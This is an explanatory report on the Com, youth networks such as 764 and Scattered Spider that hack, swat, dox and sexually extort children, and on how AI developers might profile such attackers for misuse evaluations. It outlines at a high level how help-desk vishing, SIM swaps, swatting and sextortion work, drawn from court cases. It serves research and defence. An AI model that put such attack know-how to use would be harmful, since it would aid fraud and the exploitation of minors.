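# Youth online harassment networks and the misuse of AI

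## What the networks are and the terms needed to discuss them

The Com, short for "the Community", is a loose collection of overlapping online communities, mostly English-speaking, whose members hack, harass and extort people and commit violence. Many members are minors. The Com has no central leadership and no single ideology. People meet on gaming sites and social media, move to private Discord servers or to Telegram channels, and form, abandon and rename groups as friendships form and break down.

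Agencies use several names for the Com, which makes the literature hard to search. Britain's National Crime Agency uses "Com networks". CEOP Education's *Online harm groups*, the agency's guidance for people who work with children, uses another term in its title. European police place much of the Com under "nihilistic violent extremism", meaning violence without a coherent ideological aim. That label is narrower and would hardly cover a 17-year-old who only steals cryptocurrency.

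### The FBI's three divisions

In July 2025 the FBI estimated that thousands of people, typically aged between 11 and 25, identify as current or recent members of the Com. The estimate covers people who consider themselves members, and their levels of activity vary widely, so it is not a count of offenders.

The FBI divides the Com into Hacker Com, In Real Life Com and Extortion Com, and has issued a separate notice on each. CyberScoop's *FBI alerts tie together threats of cybercrime, physical violence from The Com* covers all three. Hacker Com members break into computer systems, steal cryptocurrency and deploy ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In Real Life Com grew out of online quarrels that members took offline. Its subgroups commit kidnapping and physical extortion, and some advertise violence for a fee. Extortion Com targets girls and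 other vulnerable people, typically aged 10 to 17. Its members win a victim's trust, often by feigning romance, and then coerce the victim into sexual acts or self-harm.

These divisions classify activities better than people. According to the FBI, members often take part in more than one and keep contacts in the others in case they need someone's skills. In the BBC's *'Sadistic' online gangs of teen boys targeting children, says crime agency*, Graeme Biggar, the head of the National Crime Agency, similarly said that offenders use the same deception to extort companies over stolen data and to coerce girls into harming themselves. The agencies also classify some activities differently. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) uses nearly the same three branches, called Cyber Com, (S)extortion Com and Offline Com, but it puts false emergency calls under the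 cyber branch, while the FBI puts the sale of such calls under In Real Life Com. A model developer who assigns Hacker Com to the cybersecurity team and Extortion Com to the child safety team may be dividing one user's activity between the two teams.

### A short history

The oldest part of the Com formed around theft. In the 2010s, short or rare social media usernames brought money and prestige, and thieves stole them by first taking over the owner's phone number, a technique called SIM swapping. Control of the number could also give them access to the owner's email and cryptocurrency accounts, where the sums were much larger. *Understanding the Relationship Between 764 And The Com Network* describes the earliest Com as a cluster of servers and channels where people traded techniques for fraud, SIM swapping and intrusion, and bragged about the results. Rivals began publishing one another's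 home addresses and sending police to them, and some hired strangers to throw a brick or set a fire.

The same milieu produced groups that attacked large companies. Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, Microsoft and Okta in early 2022, relying heavily on stolen logins and on persuading employees to cooperate. Scattered Spider, which CyberScoop places in Hacker Com, has attacked more than 100 businesses since 2022. MGM Resorts estimated that one such attack, in 2023, cost it about $100 million. In August 2025 an alliance appeared called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a name that combines those of the two groups with that of a third, ShinyHunters. The alliance claimed to have stolen more than a billion records belonging to customers of the software company Salesforce. In November 2026 a new leak site went up whose operators claimed to speak for ShinyHunters. Names like these serve more as shared labels than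 as the names of distinct organisations, since people carry them from one group to the next and an arrest rarely ends their use for good.

764 did not grow out of the username trade as Scattered Spider did. A 15-year-old in Texas founded it in 2020 and named it after his ZIP code, having already taken part in CVLT, an early Com-linked group tied to child exploitation. During the pandemic, the hacking side of the Com expanded quickly and began to mix with communities that traded gore and coerced minors. 764 became the most notorious group to emerge from this mix. The hacking and exploitation groups now share members, methods and a desire for notoriety.

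Court records and news reports often use "764" for the whole Com. *Understanding the Relationship Between 764 And The Com Network* calls this a mistake and compares the Com to an ice hockey league, in which the types of crime are divisions and 764 is one famous team. 764 itself keeps breaking up. A quarrel among its members in 2022 dissolved it for a while and produced several new groups, and its fame has since drawn hundreds of imitators. Readers therefore have to check whether a claim about "764" concerns the original group, an imitator or the whole Com.

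### The crimes and the AI terms

Doxing means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, to expose them to harm. Europol (2026) notes that offenders use the details for extortion as well as harassment.

Swatting means making a false emergency report so that armed police go to a target's address. The FBI calls it the most visible crime in the Com and says it is often how newcomers join. The FBI also reports that members use swatting to distract from a cryptocurrency theft in progress.

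In a SIM swap, an attacker gets a victim's phone number moved to a SIM card that the attacker controls. Calls and login codes meant for the victim then reach the attacker.

Sextortion means coercing someone by threatening to release sexual images, which may be real or fabricated. Some offenders want money, while those in Extortion Com commonly demand more images or sexual acts, which give them more material for threats.

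Vishing, a contraction of "voice phishing", is fraud by phone call. A caller might pose as an employee who has lost a password, so that the company's help desk resets it.

A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, whereas a plain chatbot only replies to messages. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers produced by training) anyone can download and run. When people run such a model on their own machines, its developer cannot monitor what they do with it or close abusive accounts.

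Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with an AI system than with other available means. If a teenager could get the same result from a search engine and a knowledgeable friend, the uplift is zero, even if the chatbot's answer looks alarming. A misuse evaluation tests whether a model would help someone cause a specified harm. Its result depends on a threat actor profile, which is an explicit description of the assumed attacker's skill, resources, time and motive. Several developers also publish a frontier safety policy, a set of rules that ties dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards.

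### What the official figures count

The figure that journalists repeat most often comes from Britain's National Crime Agency, which announced in March 2025 that known reports of the threat had risen sixfold in the UK between 2022 and 2024. The BBC specified that these reports came from technology companies. The announcement did not give the number of reports in either year. The agency also estimated that "thousands of users" had exchanged millions of messages about sexual and physical abuse. These users include both victims and offenders, in the UK and other western countries.

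The sixfold rise in reports about the Com does not show that its crimes rose sixfold. One offender with ten accounts may generate ten reports, while a single report may cover months of abuse. Reports also rise when moderators learn what to look for or when victims learn that help exists. The National Crime Agency warned in 2025 that many victims do not recognise themselves as victims or are too scared to come forward, so some offences go unreported. In its *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026), the agency judged that awareness campaigns had very probably contributed to a rise in reports of children blackmailed for money over sexual images. The Com has very likely grown, however. Allison Nixon, a researcher at the security firm Unit 221B who has followed English-speaking cybercrime for more than a decade, told CyberScoop of a "population explosion".

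Official concern about the hacking side has grown too. The Record's *UK warns of emerging threat from ‘sadistic’ online ‘Com networks’* quotes the agency's 2025 assessment that the threat from cybercriminals in English-speaking countries was higher than in 2023. But according to the 2026 assessment, the vast majority of attacks on the UK still come from criminals abroad who want money, and only a small number come from people in the UK whose motives include notoriety. Some of those attackers are native English speakers who understand their victims, which helps them deceive staff.

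According to the same assessment, accessible AI tools are lowering the barriers for people with limited technical expertise, but the overall capabilities of cybercriminals affecting the UK did not increase in 2025. Both can be true, since more people may be able to offend while attackers in general get no better. Neither judgement is specifically about the Com.

When presenting the assessment, Biggar said that technology companies now send the agency 2,000 referrals a week (National Crime Agency, *NCA launches the National Strategic Assessment 2026*, 2026). These referrals concern child sexual abuse of every kind, so the figure does not measure the networks specifically. The speech is better evidence of the agency's priorities. Biggar described teenagers becoming cybercriminals, sexual offenders or terrorists in "the same toxic online spaces", and mentioned a joint unit set up in 2025 to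 deal with groups that practise online sadistic exploitation.

The figures on young suspects in Europol's terrorism report reveal very little about the Com, but they are easily misapplied to it. EU countries arrested 486 people for terrorism-related offences in 2025, up from 449 in 2024 and 426 in 2023. *A third of terror suspects arrested in the EU last year* (Cook, 2026), a news story about the Com and similar networks, reported that around one third of those arrested were under 18. Europol's own count is 130, about 28% of the arrests for which it knew the age, and it includes 18-year-olds as well as minors. Jihadist offences accounted for 108 of those 130 arrests.

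There is no direct European count. Cook reports that Europol keeps no statistics on nihilistic violent extremism because definitions differ and an act may be ordinary crime as well as terrorism. Member states have treated some Com incidents as terrorist offences and others as plain violence or public disorder. Europol can count online content. In June and July 2026, investigators from nine countries referred about 4,340 web addresses to online platforms for action, though one recording that users repost many times can account for many of these links. Europol also mentions hundreds of requests from national authorities about crimes in the Com's milieu. That figure is closer to a count of cases, though several requests may concern the same case.

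British counter-terrorism police are also seeing younger suspects. Olsson reports in *Victims and perpetrators of serious cybercrimes ‘younger than ever before’* that their head, Laurence Taylor, said children now account for one in five of their arrests. That share, too, covers terrorism of all kinds. Together, the figures suggest that police and platforms are encountering far more of this behaviour than they did in 2022. They do not give the number of active offenders, and none of them measures AI's contribution.

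### Three kinds of evidence about AI

Claims about AI and the Com rely on three kinds of evidence that writers often don't distinguish: AI use documented inside these networks, AI use by comparable low-skill offenders elsewhere, and AI capabilities shown only in tests.

The most direct evidence is documented use inside the networks. A court filing, a seized phone or a developer's account logs may show that a member used a particular system for a particular crime. Such records are slow to appear, since many become available only after an arrest, and they are easy to overcount. For example, CyberScoop's summary of the FBI notice on Hacker Com lists voice modulators among the members' tools but does not describe them as AI. A voice modulator can be a simple audio effect that long predates voice cloning.

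AI use by comparable offenders elsewhere is easier to find. The National Crime Agency writes about AI in organised crime generally, and Europol describes extremists of various ideologies who make propaganda with image generators, recruit with chatbots and research attacks with AI applications. Applying such findings to the Com requires an argument that the offenders are alike in relevant ways, and sometimes they are not. For example, the National Crime Agency expects AI translation to help fraudsters who speak no English to deceive British victims. This is of little use to a teenager from Manchester, who may even lose the advantage of already speaking English.

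Tests show what a model can do under conditions set by a researcher, with that researcher's skill, budget and patience. They cannot show that anyone has committed the crime, or that a 15-year-old could repeat the result. But unlike court records, tests can reveal a risk before anyone commits the crime, so a lack of known cases is no reason to dismiss their results.

A misuse evaluation belongs to this last kind, and it depends on who the testers assume the attacker is. They might assume a lone novice who asks for malware, or a well-funded foreign intelligence service. A member of the Com may instead be a 16-year-old fluent English speaker who can get missing skills from others in a group chat, and may want an audience as much as money. The question for an evaluator is whether a model that is safe against the attackers its developer imagined is also safe against Com members.

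## The members' skills, motives, organisation and resources

Most of the evidence for a threat actor profile of the Com concerns members who got caught. US court records describe in some detail the members who coerce victims, while journalists who trace accounts across chat channels have found out more about the hackers. Neither source covers the youngest members well.

### Whom US prosecutors have charged

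The fullest count of defendants comes from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. Its researchers searched news reports, press releases and court filings for defendants connected with 764 or with two older groups, CVLT and Greggy's Cult, then confirmed each connection in court records. *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025) reports 33 such defendants as of 20 December 2025, 31 of them in federal court. Twenty-two of the federal cases concerned 764 itself.

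All the defendants were male. Of the members of 764 facing federal charges, 82% were under 25 when police arrested them, and the youngest was 18. These figures are a poor guide to the age at which members start offending. The only two minors in the count faced state charges, in Texas and Oregon. Federal prosecutors did not bring what an FBI official called a "first-in-the-nation" case against a teenage participant in 764 until 2026, CyberScoop reported. Some adult defendants had also been active as children. One Florida man admitted sharing 764 material as a minor, denied any involvement after his 18th birthday, and received seven years in prison for possessing child sexual abuse material.

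The federal defendants faced 157 counts. Of these, 93 (59%) concerned child sexual abuse material and 30 (19%) concerned the coercion, enticement or sexual exploitation of a minor. Twelve defendants, all leaders or administrators, were charged with running a child exploitation enterprise, a charge that requires evidence that at least three people knowingly ran the criminal organisation. The only fraud charge was one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and nobody was charged with computer intrusion. This is partly because the researchers looked for ties to 764 and its predecessors, so a Com member whose only known crime was stealing cryptocurrency would not appear. The study describes the members who coerce victims and should not be treated as representative of the Com as a whole.

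NCITE reports a 350% increase in federal indictments of 764 members in 2025, but its other totals fit a rise from four to 14, which would be 250%. Part of the rise comes from prosecutors catching up with older activity. Every federal indictment of CVLT and Greggy's Cult members dates from 2025, for activity mainly between 2019 and 2021. In December 2025, the FBI reported more than 350 open investigations into 764 and similar groups, so the sample will probably grow a great deal. *Prosecuting 764*, by Rottweiler, Harms and colleagues, has since extended the work to related sextortion groups within the Com.

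At the end of 2025, most of these cases were still allegations. Courts had sentenced only four of the federal defendants, to between seven and 30 years. Some cases have since progressed. Prasan Nepal, a 21-year-old from North Carolina, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiracy to sexually exploit a child, according to the Justice Department's *Leader of Global Violent Extremist Network ‘764’ Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy* (2026).

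### People active in both hacking and harm groups

In an investigation for KrebsOnSecurity (2024), the journalist Brian Krebs followed the accounts of well-known hackers across Telegram and Discord and found several of them in channels devoted to extorting children.

The best-documented link is to the 2023 attack on MGM Resorts. A Telegram account had offered journalists interviews about the attack, and Krebs found its user ID number in channels whose members extort young people into harming themselves. An ID number is stronger evidence than a nickname, which anyone can copy. Krebs identified the account's owner as a 17-year-old who had belonged to Lapsus$ at 15 and was arrested by British police in July 2024.

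Krebs found a similar overlap among the thieves who stole customer records from users of Snowflake, a cloud data company, and extorted more than 160 organisations. A person who claimed responsibility for some of these thefts divided their time between channels about SIM swapping and communities that harass and stalk people. Two other men, James McCarty and Kya Nelson, hacked into home security cameras, then swatted the owners and recorded the police response. Both had also been members of CVLT and had taken part in exploiting teenagers. Each was sentenced to seven years for the swatting.

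Other cases in the article are weaker evidence of overlap. Prosecutors charged the administrator of a forum for stolen databases with possessing child sexual abuse material, but possession does not show that he belonged to a harm group. Krebs also chose prominent offenders, so his cases cannot show what share of the Com's hackers coerce children. They do establish that some do, including people involved in some of the largest thefts and break-ins. A recent indictment also suggests overlap, because the Arizona defendant charged with wire fraud is also charged with leading 764 and exploiting children.

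### Zhang's six attributes

Turning such evidence into a test requires a common format. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes one with six attributes, each with four or five tiers. An evaluator chooses a tier, or a range of tiers, for every attribute before the test.

| Attribute | What it measures | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
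|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Skill in using and changing AI models | S1 prompts a model through an existing interface; S2 runs a model on equipment they control; S3 builds tools and automated workflows around models; S4 alters a model's parameters; S5 goes beyond what the field thought possible |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | What the attacker knows about the crime without AI | P1 nothing relevant; P2 knows the concepts and can follow instructions; P3 can plan an approach; P4 can carry it out and fix problems alone; P5 has mastered the field and innovates |
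| Organisational capacity (C) | The people the attacker works with | C1 one to four people who share all the work; C2 about four to 12 with an informal leader; C3 12 to 30 with defined roles; C4 30 to 100 under central command; C5 a lasting institution of 100 or more |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Equipment and access the attacker already has | I1 what anyone can get; I2 restricted resources that someone else controls; I3 purpose-built resources of their own; I4 large permanent facilities |
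| Financial capacity (F) | Money available for the operation | F1 under $1,000; F2 up to $50,000; F3 up to $1 million; F4 up to $10 million; F5 more |
| Time horizon (T) | Length of the effort, including preparation | T1 under a day; T2 up to a week; T3 up to a month; T4 up to six months; T5 longer |

Technical sophistication and domain knowledge are easy to confuse. Technical sophistication covers only skill with AI, so a gifted hacker who has only used a chatbot through its website belongs in S1. The hacker's skill at breaking into networks counts as domain knowledge.

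Zhang drew the tier boundaries from earlier research where he could. The organisational tiers follow a typology that another researcher had applied to 254 cases in a terrorism database. The financial tiers draw on 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Zhang set the time tiers by combining data on how long terrorists plan with data on how long hackers stay inside a network before anyone notices, and he acknowledges that these measure different phases of an operation. Neither dataset is much help in evaluating a hoax call made in one evening.

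Applying the tiers also takes judgement, as Zhang's two worked examples show. One is a radicalised graduate researcher with little experience of AI beyond consumer interfaces. This fits the description of S1, but Zhang assigns S2. The other is a criminal group of five with "intermediate" AI fluency. That is the label for S2, but Zhang assigns S3. An evaluator should therefore write down the evidence for each tier next to the code, so that others can dispute the rating.

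Zhang designed the taxonomy for cyberattacks and for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Applying it to sextortion means stretching the term "domain knowledge" to include, for example, how to win a lonely teenager's trust.

### Three members on the scale

On the available evidence, three common kinds of Com member would fall roughly as follows.

| Attribute | Newcomer | Experienced phone fraudster | Member who coerces victims |
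|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | S1 | S1–S2 | S1 |
| Prior domain knowledge | P1–P2 | P4 | P3–P4 |
| Organisational capacity | C1–C2 | C2–C3 | C2–C3 |
| Operational infrastructure | I1 | I2 | I1 |
| Financial capacity | F1 | F2–F4 | F1–F2 |
| Time horizon | T1–T2 | T2–T4 | T5 |

The row for technical sophistication has the least evidence, because court records about these groups seldom mention AI. KrebsOnSecurity relays one report from inside the hacking side that members of the Snowflake group harassed a security researcher with AI-generated fake nude images, which consumer tools would have been enough to make. Placing the phone fraudster as high as S2 rests on a guess that someone who already manages other attack software could also run an open-weight model.

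The newcomer's column also relies heavily on inference, because courts often seal juvenile records. Newcomers often enter through swatting, which requires no money or restricted access. Some attempt far worse. In NCITE's Oregon case, a 14-year-old allegedly posted plans in the 764 network's chatrooms for a bombing and a mass shooting at a shopping mall. T1–T2 describes a newcomer's typical first offence, so it would be a bad guide to a case like this.

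Individual careers provide evidence about the phone fraudster. Krebs identified the person who claimed some of the Snowflake thefts as a 26-year-old software engineer in Ontario, known as an accomplished SIM swapper. By 2020, his earlier group had been implicated in vishing attacks on people working from home. Several years of such work support P4. SIM swappers also use phone company employees' login details, which the company can cancel, and this fits Zhang's definition of I2. The thieves noticed the weakness in Snowflake customers' accounts at the end of 2023 and were claiming victims in May 2024, so the campaign falls in T4, though a single fraud may take only days. Their wealth is harder to rate. Telegram channels rank the 100 richest SIM swappers, and this suspect stood 24th, but such rankings are not reliable evidence of wealth.

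The member who coerces victims stands out for persistence. According to Just Security's *How the DOJ is Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism as Domestic Terrorism*, prosecutors accuse Baron Martin, the 21-year-old defendant in the Arizona case, of abusing at least nine victims over more than two years. His attorney said Martin would plead not guilty. NCITE found that leaders of 764 keep rosters of members' responsibilities, which suggests the defined roles of tier C3, although many subgroups are probably smaller than the size assumed for that tier. Members find victims on ordinary platforms such as Discord, Roblox and Instagram, so they need little money and no special access.

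The Com fits Zhang's organisational tiers badly. The tiers are based on the assumption that larger groups have more hierarchy, which is not true of the Com, and a member who works alone can still use the skills of contacts. A newcomer who knows nothing about breaking into accounts belongs in P1, but may have help from someone in P4 the same day. Evaluators could therefore write two profiles for each member type, one for the member alone and one for the member with contacts.

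### What the six attributes leave out

Zhang limits the taxonomy to capacities that help someone cause harm with AI, so it excludes motive. But motive affects which attacks an evaluator should expect from the Com, because members often do things that an equally skilled criminal who wanted only money would avoid.

Much of this activity comes from a desire for status. According to KrebsOnSecurity, leading members constantly argue over who carried out the most impressive theft. The Snowflake suspect named victims in a public channel before their data went on sale, while the group was demanding ransoms in private. Prosecutors told Good Morning America that Martin called himself the "king of extortion". Someone who wants this kind of reputation may consider an attack worth weeks of effort even if it earns no money.

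Cruelty can also be the aim of a crime. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police warned that offenders in some groups use sextortion to control victims and make them produce more extreme material, rather than for money or sexual gratification. Other members want money or sexual gratification, and one person may have all of these motives. An evaluation that measures harm only in financial losses would give a low score to some of the worst things these groups do.

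Many members seem undeterred by arrest. Some have swatted and doxed the federal agents investigating them, and a few investigators now black out their names in court documents. Whoever ran the account that Krebs traced was offering interviews about MGM while the company was still trying to remove the intruders. Such behaviour may reflect bravado, or a belief that minors escape serious punishment. In Swedish court records, a 14-year-old who stabbed a man in 2024 recalled an older member assuring him that he had little to fear at his age. The difference matters for safeguards because a police visit may deter members who expect no punishment but may not deter those who enjoy the risk.

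Time horizon is a poor measure of free time because it records only how many weeks an operation lasts. A teenager who spends every evening on a victim gets the same tier as an adult who spends an hour a week over the same period. These court records don't show how many hours members spend, but some circumstances suggest that many have time to spare. Krebs describes two administrators of criminal sites, aged 21 and 23, as living with their parents. The Snowflake suspect, however, was a software engineer.

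Fluent English is also a resource, especially on the phone, where a caller who sounds like a colleague may be more useful than a better programmer. Krebs calls the MGM attack the first known case of native English speakers in the US and Britain working with ransomware gangs based in Russia. A British 17-year-old told reporters that the attack began with a call to a support employee.

The members who coerce children also have unusually easy access to them. According to NCITE, most victims are between 11 and 17, and most perpetrators are under 25, many of them under 18. The two groups play the same games and use the same slang, so a victim's parents may see nothing odd in the friendship. Many of these offenders don't need to pose as children, so a test of whether AI would help an adult do that doesn't cover how they operate.

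### How reputation, rivalry and recordings sustain the groups

In 764, a member's reputation determines which channels they can enter. NCITE found that senior members oversee the recruitment of both members and victims, and that applicants often have to show involvement in a crime before leaders admit them to higher-level channels. A recording can serve as proof of that involvement. The group can also use the recording to threaten the victim, and the person who made it gains status. Because the recording incriminates that person, the group can use it against them too.

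This makes it hard to distinguish offenders from victims. The Swedish boy said that the older member had blackmailed him into the stabbing. Some newcomers are therefore acting on someone else's motives, so it would be inaccurate to profile every user as a willing offender.

Rivalry among the hackers is often about money. Members try to steal from one another, and KrebsOnSecurity describes competing cryptocurrency thieves who hired strangers to firebomb, beat or kidnap their rivals. Doxing has also become a business. One group helped run a site where victims could pay to have their details removed.

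Quarrels and arrests have not ended 764. Police arrested its founder in August 2021, and a Texas court later sentenced him to 80 years in prison, but other members kept recruiting. The recordings also survive an arrest if others have copies. However, the recordings that members keep as trophies can also be evidence against them. In the Florida case, FBI agents found a drive on which the defendant had sorted his collection into labelled folders, one of them named "764".

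### Whether the Com is a distinct actor

Some members of the Com are adults, including some who lead, and a profile that assumes every member is a child would miss them. Jairo Jaime Tinajero, a member of two offshoots of 764, was 25 when he pleaded guilty to crimes that included conspiracy to murder a victim, according to *The Sadistic Network*, an account drawn from court records. Many of the people in court are adults, which a sceptic could take as evidence that the Com is only a collection of ordinary criminals, some of them young, but federal prosecutions exaggerate the share of adults for the reasons given above.

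Some members are skilled. Two men aged 20 and 25 pleaded guilty to hacking into a Drug Enforcement Administration portal connected to 16 federal databases, and other hackers got into an FBI information-sharing programme by posing as a company's chief executive. They seem better at deceiving people and finding weak spots than at inventing new techniques. The Snowflake accounts, for example, were protected only by a username and password. Still, someone who can do this is much more capable than the "low-skilled actor" in many threat models.

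The networks also overlap with organised crime and extremism. Com members worked with the ransomware gang ALPHV on the MGM attack. Tinajero pleaded guilty to racketeering conspiracy and agreed that a terrorism provision should apply to his sentence. Canada listed 764 as a terrorist entity in December 2025. A developer might reasonably ask why its existing profiles for cybercriminals and terrorists are not enough.

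Standard cybercriminal and terrorist profiles are not enough to describe the Com's members because they separate things that the Com brings together. The cybercriminal profile doesn't account for someone who works for weeks without pay to humiliate a stranger, and the terrorist profile is built around a cause. Neither covers an attacker who can get help from a skilled caller in one chat and a doxer in another. The evidence for a distinct social setting is much stronger than the evidence for a distinct type of person. An evaluator would do better to describe several kinds of member with a shared pool of contacts than to invent one average Com hacker.

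### The dispute over "nihilistic violent extremism"

The US Justice Department uses the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for some of the people in this setting. It defines them as people who commit crimes to further "political, social, or religious goals" that come mainly from hatred of society and a wish to make it collapse through chaos.

Some critics suspected that the label was meant to draw attention away from white supremacist violence. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls this criticism overstated and argues that the term had probably been in development for years. It cites a preliminary NCITE review, which found more than two dozen earlier arrests that would fit the new category. These arrests are some evidence that the category describes real cases, though they don't show that its definition is good.

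Even the label's critics need a category like it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism, uses the term "subcultures of nihilistic violence" instead. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) attributes 16 incidents, or 22%, to these subcultures, more than to any other motive the researchers could identify. It links six incidents to Islamic State.

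Writing in Just Security in 2025, ISD analysts Steven Rai and Cody Zoschak objected that officials could apply the label "nihilistic violent extremism" to attacks with an obscure but real political logic. They accept that 764 is a serious threat with mainly non-ideological motives, and they praise the government's work against its leaders. ISD (2025) summarises the concern as a vague term becoming a catch-all. Clifford (2026), in *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing*, goes further, arguing that the category covers too wide a range of behaviour to be useful at all. Jacob Ware of the Council on Foreign Relations told PolitiFact that prosecutors or a politicised FBI could use the label to obscure other ideological influences.

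The critics have the stronger argument about the definition. It requires political, social or religious goals, but NCITE, which uses the label in the title of its own publication, found that members of 764 care less about advancing a cause than about status and recognition. Read strictly, the definition would exclude many members of 764, the group that did most to prompt it. The defenders are right that these crimes have enough in common to justify a shared name, and ISD's category provides one without requiring a goal.

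The choice of name has legal consequences. Mark Rasch, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Krebs that terrorism charges can bring extra investigative tools and longer sentences but also make a conviction harder to get. The name can also affect how an AI developer looks for misuse. A developer that assigns the problem to a team searching for extremist doctrine may overlook a user who wants help controlling a victim and never mentions a cause.

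## How the crimes work without AI and what limits them

Judging how much AI adds requires knowing what members of the Com achieve without it and what limits them. Three British prosecutions that ended in 2026 provide fairly detailed evidence of both. They concern a break-in at a large public body, a series of swatting calls and the sexual coercion of girls. Each crime happens in stages, and most stages need something scarce, such as technical skill, a convincing voice or a victim's trust. AI adds to what members can do only where it supplies one of these scarce things better or more easily than they can already get it.

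The published accounts of these cases do not mention AI, so they can serve as an imperfect baseline. The swatting case came to light in 2019, years before ChatGPT. But the other two investigations began in 2023 and 2024, when chatbots were widely available to teenagers, and police may not have looked for signs of their use.

### Account takeover and the attack on Transport for London

An account takeover usually has four stages. The attacker collects information about someone with the right access, gets a company to hand over that person's phone number or login, uses that to reach something valuable, and turns it into money or a reputation.

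SIM swaps are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting help from a phone company insider or obtaining an insider's login. *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group* (Krebs, 2025) describes three groups that tricked T-Mobile employees into giving up their passwords and together broke into the company's network more than 100 times in the second half of 2022. The phone company can stop a swap by refusing to transfer the victim's number. If it doesn't, the losses can be large. Noah Urban, a member of Scattered Spider who used SIM swaps to steal cryptocurrency, was sentenced in August 2025, at age 20, to ten years in prison and ordered to repay $13 million to more than 30 victims.

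When the target is a company, the attacker often needs its help desk to reset a password. The best-documented British intrusion is the one at Transport for London (TfL). Owen Flowers, who had just turned 17, and Thalha Jubair, who was 18, were inside its systems from 31 August to 3 September 2024. According to the judge's remarks in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Flowers and Jubair* (2026), they worked with unidentified others. They combined sophisticated software with social engineering, which means deceiving people into granting access.

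How they first got in is less certain than many reports suggest. Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced over TfL attack* says the attack began when the hackers deceived the help desk, but The Stack notes that TfL never published exactly how they got in. The National Crime Agency found that Flowers had also accessed an online tool selling stolen logins, though it does not connect the tool to the TfL break-in.

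Other cases provide firmer evidence about help desks. The 2023 attack on MGM Resorts reportedly began with a call to one. Admin By Request, a security vendor, cites two more. The chairman of the retailer Marks & Spencer said that attackers posed as an employee and persuaded an outside service desk to reset login details. At Clorox, an American manufacturer, an intruder called the outsourced support desk and asked for a password reset. The scarce resource at this stage is a caller who sounds like a colleague and stays calm, and a defender can stop the attack by not taking the caller's word. But some groups get in without making a call. Krebs, in *Scattered Spider*, reports that Tyler Buchanan, a 24-year-old Briton, pleaded guilty in April 2026 over a series of deceptive text messages. The group used them to get into at least a dozen technology companies, which led to thefts of tens of millions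 of dollars in cryptocurrency.

Once attackers are inside a network, their technical skill limits what they can do. The judge said Flowers had very sophisticated knowledge of hacking. According to CTV News, TfL discovered the attack on 1 September but needed two more days to get the intruders out. The intruders stopped only when TfL cut off all remote access and disconnected its computers from the internet. A defender can therefore still stop an attack at this stage, but doing so severely disrupts its own operations.

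The attack did considerable harm, even though trains and buses kept running. The National Crime Agency counted 148 systems out of action, and all 27,000 employees had to visit an office to reset their passwords. The intruders also accessed the names and contact details of about seven million customers, according to CTV News; Computer Weekly puts the number of travellers affected at ten million. The judge put the cost at about £25 million, the agency at £29 million and Computer Weekly at almost £40 million. The agency also says the attack could have caused £56 billion in damage if it had shut down the transport network, a figure the judge called "highly speculative" because the pair had neither caused nor intended a shutdown.

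The last stage, turning access into money, mattered little in this case. The judge found that the main motive was "selfish bravado", and Flowers had broadcast the hack to a small audience as it happened. Difficulty in laundering money does not deter someone who mainly wants to be admired, but it can expose those who do take money. Computer Weekly reports, from US court filings, that investigators got a significant breakthrough when Jubair ordered a takeaway with gift vouchers bought through a cryptocurrency wallet that police had already linked to Scattered Spider. *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026) summarises the American charges, which link Jubair and other members to 120 intrusions and at least $115 million in ransom payments. No court has yet tested those allegations.

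Both men pleaded guilty on 22 June 2026, the first day of their trial, to conspiring to commit unauthorised acts that caused or risked serious damage. Flowers also admitted conspiring to attack two American healthcare providers. The Crown Prosecution Service brought the case, and its *Cyberhackers who targeted TfL jailed for more than five years each* describes chats in which Flowers acknowledged that locking one of the providers' systems might kill a patient on life support. Police arrested him on 6 September 2024 while he was still inside the providers' networks. On 16 July 2026, Flowers, by then 18, and Jubair, 20, each received five and a half years in prison.

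The same approach can do more damage, and it cost MGM an estimated $100 million. But courts have established much less about the casino and retail attacks. Caesars Entertainment, another casino company, reportedly paid a $15 million ransom in 2023, though sources disagree about whether Scattered Spider was responsible. In July 2025, British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the attacks on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods. The Record's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced to 5.5 years* reported a year later that nobody had yet been charged.

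Arrests can also interrupt these crimes, at least for a while. The National Crime Agency says its action against Flowers and Jubair effectively halted Scattered Spider's criminal activity, and Microsoft agrees that the arrests weakened the group. The Record dates this disruption to arrests in September 2024, but that is hard to reconcile with the retail attacks of 2025, so the agency's later arrests seem a better explanation.

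### Doxing and swatting

Swatting requires far less than a corporate break-in. A caller can send armed police to a victim with only a location, a story that an emergency operator will believe and the nerve to tell it.

SC Media's *Man sentenced for role in swatting attacks* (2026) describes the case of Callum Dare, a 26-year-old Welshman who helped run Doxbin, a site where people publish others' private details. Dare encouraged and helped other people to choose targets, and he edited footage of emergency services responding to hoaxes into montages meant to inspire more, but he made no swatting calls himself. One hoax was a bomb threat to the Los Angeles police, and another targeted a programmer in Canada. A third, which claimed there were nail bombs and hostages at a Cardiff hotel, led to the evacuation of a busy street.

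Dare pleaded guilty to encouraging malicious communications and possessing articles for fraud, and was sentenced in July 2026 to two years and three months in prison. Parke (2026), in *Man who encouraged hoax calls that led to ‘widespread panic’ loses sentence*, reported in September that the Court of Appeal had rejected his challenge. Dare's crimes are better documented than his ties to the Com. His main link to the group is Doxbin, which Krebs's sources say Jubair also administered.

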